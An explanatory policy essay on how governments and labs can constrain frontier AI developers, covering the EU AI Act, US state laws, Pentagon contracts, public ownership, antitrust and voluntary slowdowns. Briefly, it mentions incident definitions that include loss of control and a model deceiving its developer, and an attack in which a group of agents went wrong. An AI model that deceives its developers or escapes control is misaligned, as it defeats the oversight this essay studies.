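The European Union has the strongest binding powers over frontier models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimated compute of GPT-4. Developers must test these models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

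The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $137 million based on its 2025 revenue of $4.58 billion, and about $1 billion based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

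These powers took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. They work best on models that a company sells in Europe. The Commission has much less to act on when a lab uses a new model only for its own research in California, although the most serious risks may first appear there. A lab that dislikes an order can also keep a product out of Europe, though it would lose the sales.

American states have passed weaker laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its annualised revenue in late October, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

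Illinois law requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. The accord's signatories have promised the president something similar, but they can abandon that promise without breaking the law.

A reporting deadline applies only to what the law counts as an incident. A California law in force since January 2026 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it. A deadline also can't start until the developer knows what has happened, and OpenAI didn't know until around 20 July.

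Congress could strengthen these state laws or override them. It is now considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes risk management and independent evaluation, much as the accord does. In June, members of both parties released a draft that would have temporarily blocked many state AI laws (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). A weak federal law that replaced the state ones could leave the labs with fewer binding duties than they have now.

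### The Pentagon as a customer

The government can also pressure a lab by refusing to buy from it. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and fire on targets without human control.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure the government had mainly used against suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

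Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that it had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. The administration still included Anthropic in the September accord and the December meeting.

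Purchasing power works quickly and needs no new law, but officials can use it for whatever they want. In this case they used it to try to remove Anthropic's safety limits. They could do without Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to take its place, so competition between labs strengthened the government's position and made it harder for a lab to keep a restriction that its rivals might not demand.

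The dispute could also discourage honest reporting. Michael led the Pentagon's side and is now building the system for reporting incidents. A lab may hesitate to send bad news to an official whose department recently tried to cut it off from government business.

### Public ownership

In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50% of leading AI companies through compulsory transfers of shares. He wants half so that the public can help make the companies' decisions, and he would spend the proceeds on health care, education and housing. Altman asked to meet him and said he also wanted the public to own shares, but rejected the 50% figure, according to Cappelletti and Kim.

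Trump prefers that AI companies give the public a stake voluntarily. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that he had been discussing a government stake with OpenAI for more than a year. Companies would give shares to a fund that might pay citizens directly, much as Alaska shares its oil income with residents. Trump's government already owns shares in other companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

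In November, OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. At those valuations, half of OpenAI would be worth about $625 billion and half of Anthropic about $750 billion. Together that is roughly $4,000 for every American, but a fund would have to wait for dividends or sell its shares to get the cash. The companies would probably challenge a compulsory transfer in court, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

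A shareholder can own much of a company without controlling it. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and a public fund could hold half the company on the same terms. Sanders's plan would therefore need voting rights as well as shares to give the public control, and Trump's would mainly share out the profits.

A government that owned much of a lab would lose money whenever it delayed a model or fined the company. It might also find it harder to let the company fail. House progressives have drafted a non-binding resolution against rescuing AI companies with public money, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. A government that both regulated and partly owned a lab would have a strong reason to ignore such a resolution.

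### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The inquiry is mainly about safety, although the FTC also enforces competition law. Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. But Ferguson runs both the FTC and the voluntary programme, so he has to investigate companies whose cooperation he also wants.

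Competition law hinders some safety measures. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If several labs agreed not to train larger models for six months, customers could argue that a cartel had made them pay more for worse products, even if the labs had acted out of concern for safety.

OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Thayer thinks the accord should end the companies' "dubious" request for an exemption. But the accord doesn't protect the companies from private lawsuits, even with the president's signature. Crowell & Moring points out that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development, and that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise further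 antitrust concerns.

Congress could require every lab to wait before using a new model for research, so that the labs would not need to agree among themselves. It could also write a narrow antitrust exemption that lets labs share incident reports and safety tests but excludes any discussion of prices, wages or customers. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a similar defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises.

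An exemption that covered the pace of development would be riskier. The leading labs would save on research, and newcomers would find it harder to overtake them. Semafor's Reed Albergotti, quoted by UA.News, argues that a slowdown would also make it easier for investors to see how the labs could become profitable. These benefits are a good reason for someone outside the industry to decide when a slowdown begins and ends, though they don't make the labs' warnings false.

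### What the labs have done on their own

Until 2026 Amodei argued that it was too early to slow down. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Amodei still considers the 2023 pause letter premature. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong.

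He also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The company's own safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside access doesn't fully solve this problem, since Anthropic also decided what to redact from METR's November assessment.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work during the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the steps as experiments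 that Anthropic has not promised to make permanent.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. That disclosure makes the claim more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Going public has given outsiders one binding check on what Anthropic tells them, though it covers only matters important to investors.

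Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than the last. If a lab normally takes 120 days to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

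Both waiting periods exempt safety work, which isn't always easy to separate from other research. For example, a better method for finding a model's mistakes can make it both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides which research is exempt under the voluntary rule, but if the rule were a law, a regulator would need enough expertise to challenge that decision.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. According to UA.News, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before moving to the next level, starting with people's ability to monitor and understand what a model is doing.

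OpenAI suggests tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare. The measure could also miss much of what labs gain from later training and from letting a model compute for longer on each question. OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that went over the limit.

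Other critics think both companies are doing too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence even as it tries to set them a good example. If these critics are right about how hard the problem is, a six-week delay at one lab would make almost no difference.

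### What the new Congress could do

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November essay, argues that voluntary steps are not enough and sets out what a federal law should contain. As Diario TI summarizes the proposal, frontier companies would assess a model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee.

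The proposal would have been useful in July, because it covers models that labs have not released. But Amodei doesn't say how capable a model must be before the rules apply, or what level of risk is unacceptable. He would leave those decisions to a qualified agency, so the law's strength would depend on the agency's staff and independence.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear on this point. A draft bill the company was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of its senior lobbyists then promised to revise the section on state law, according to UA.News.

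The balance of power in Washington will shift when the new Congress meets in January. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. He and Representative Greg Casar are leading a bill to ban superintelligence. A strict bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it, so it is unlikely to become law without Republican support.

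A majority in either chamber of Congress can investigate the labs without passing a law. It can hold hearings and compel executives to testify or hand over documents, and neither the president nor the other chamber can veto the investigation. Congress could also create a permanent committee with expert staff and a legal right to information, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. The labs would remain privately owned, but legislators would no longer depend on what the companies chose to publish.

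### Whether a few labs are easier to oversee

A government can inspect five labs much more easily than five hundred. If it placed 20 inspectors in each of five labs and paid each inspector $500,000 a year, the salaries would cost $50 million a year. That is about 0.15% of what Anthropic alone earned in the first nine months of 2026, so a small fee on the labs could pay for the programme.

Inspectors would be harder to find. Most people who understand very large training runs learned about them at one of these labs, where they can earn more than $500,000 a year. An inspector who hoped to return to a lab might avoid offending it, especially since there are so few labs that making enemies at one or two would rule out a large share of the available jobs.

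The government also loses more by blocking a model when few other labs offer a comparable one. If officials block one of five similar models, customers can use the other four. If one lab is far ahead, blocking its model means giving up the best tool for medicine, defence and the government's own work. The lab can then bargain over the rules, and officials may accept its assurances because they have no comparable model with which to check them.

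More developers would weaken each lab's bargaining power, but inspectors would have more to watch and an irreversible release would be more likely. Oversight is therefore likely to work best with a few labs of similar capability and inspectors who have a legal right to see their internal models. The labs are close enough in capability today, but inspectors in the United States don't yet have that right.
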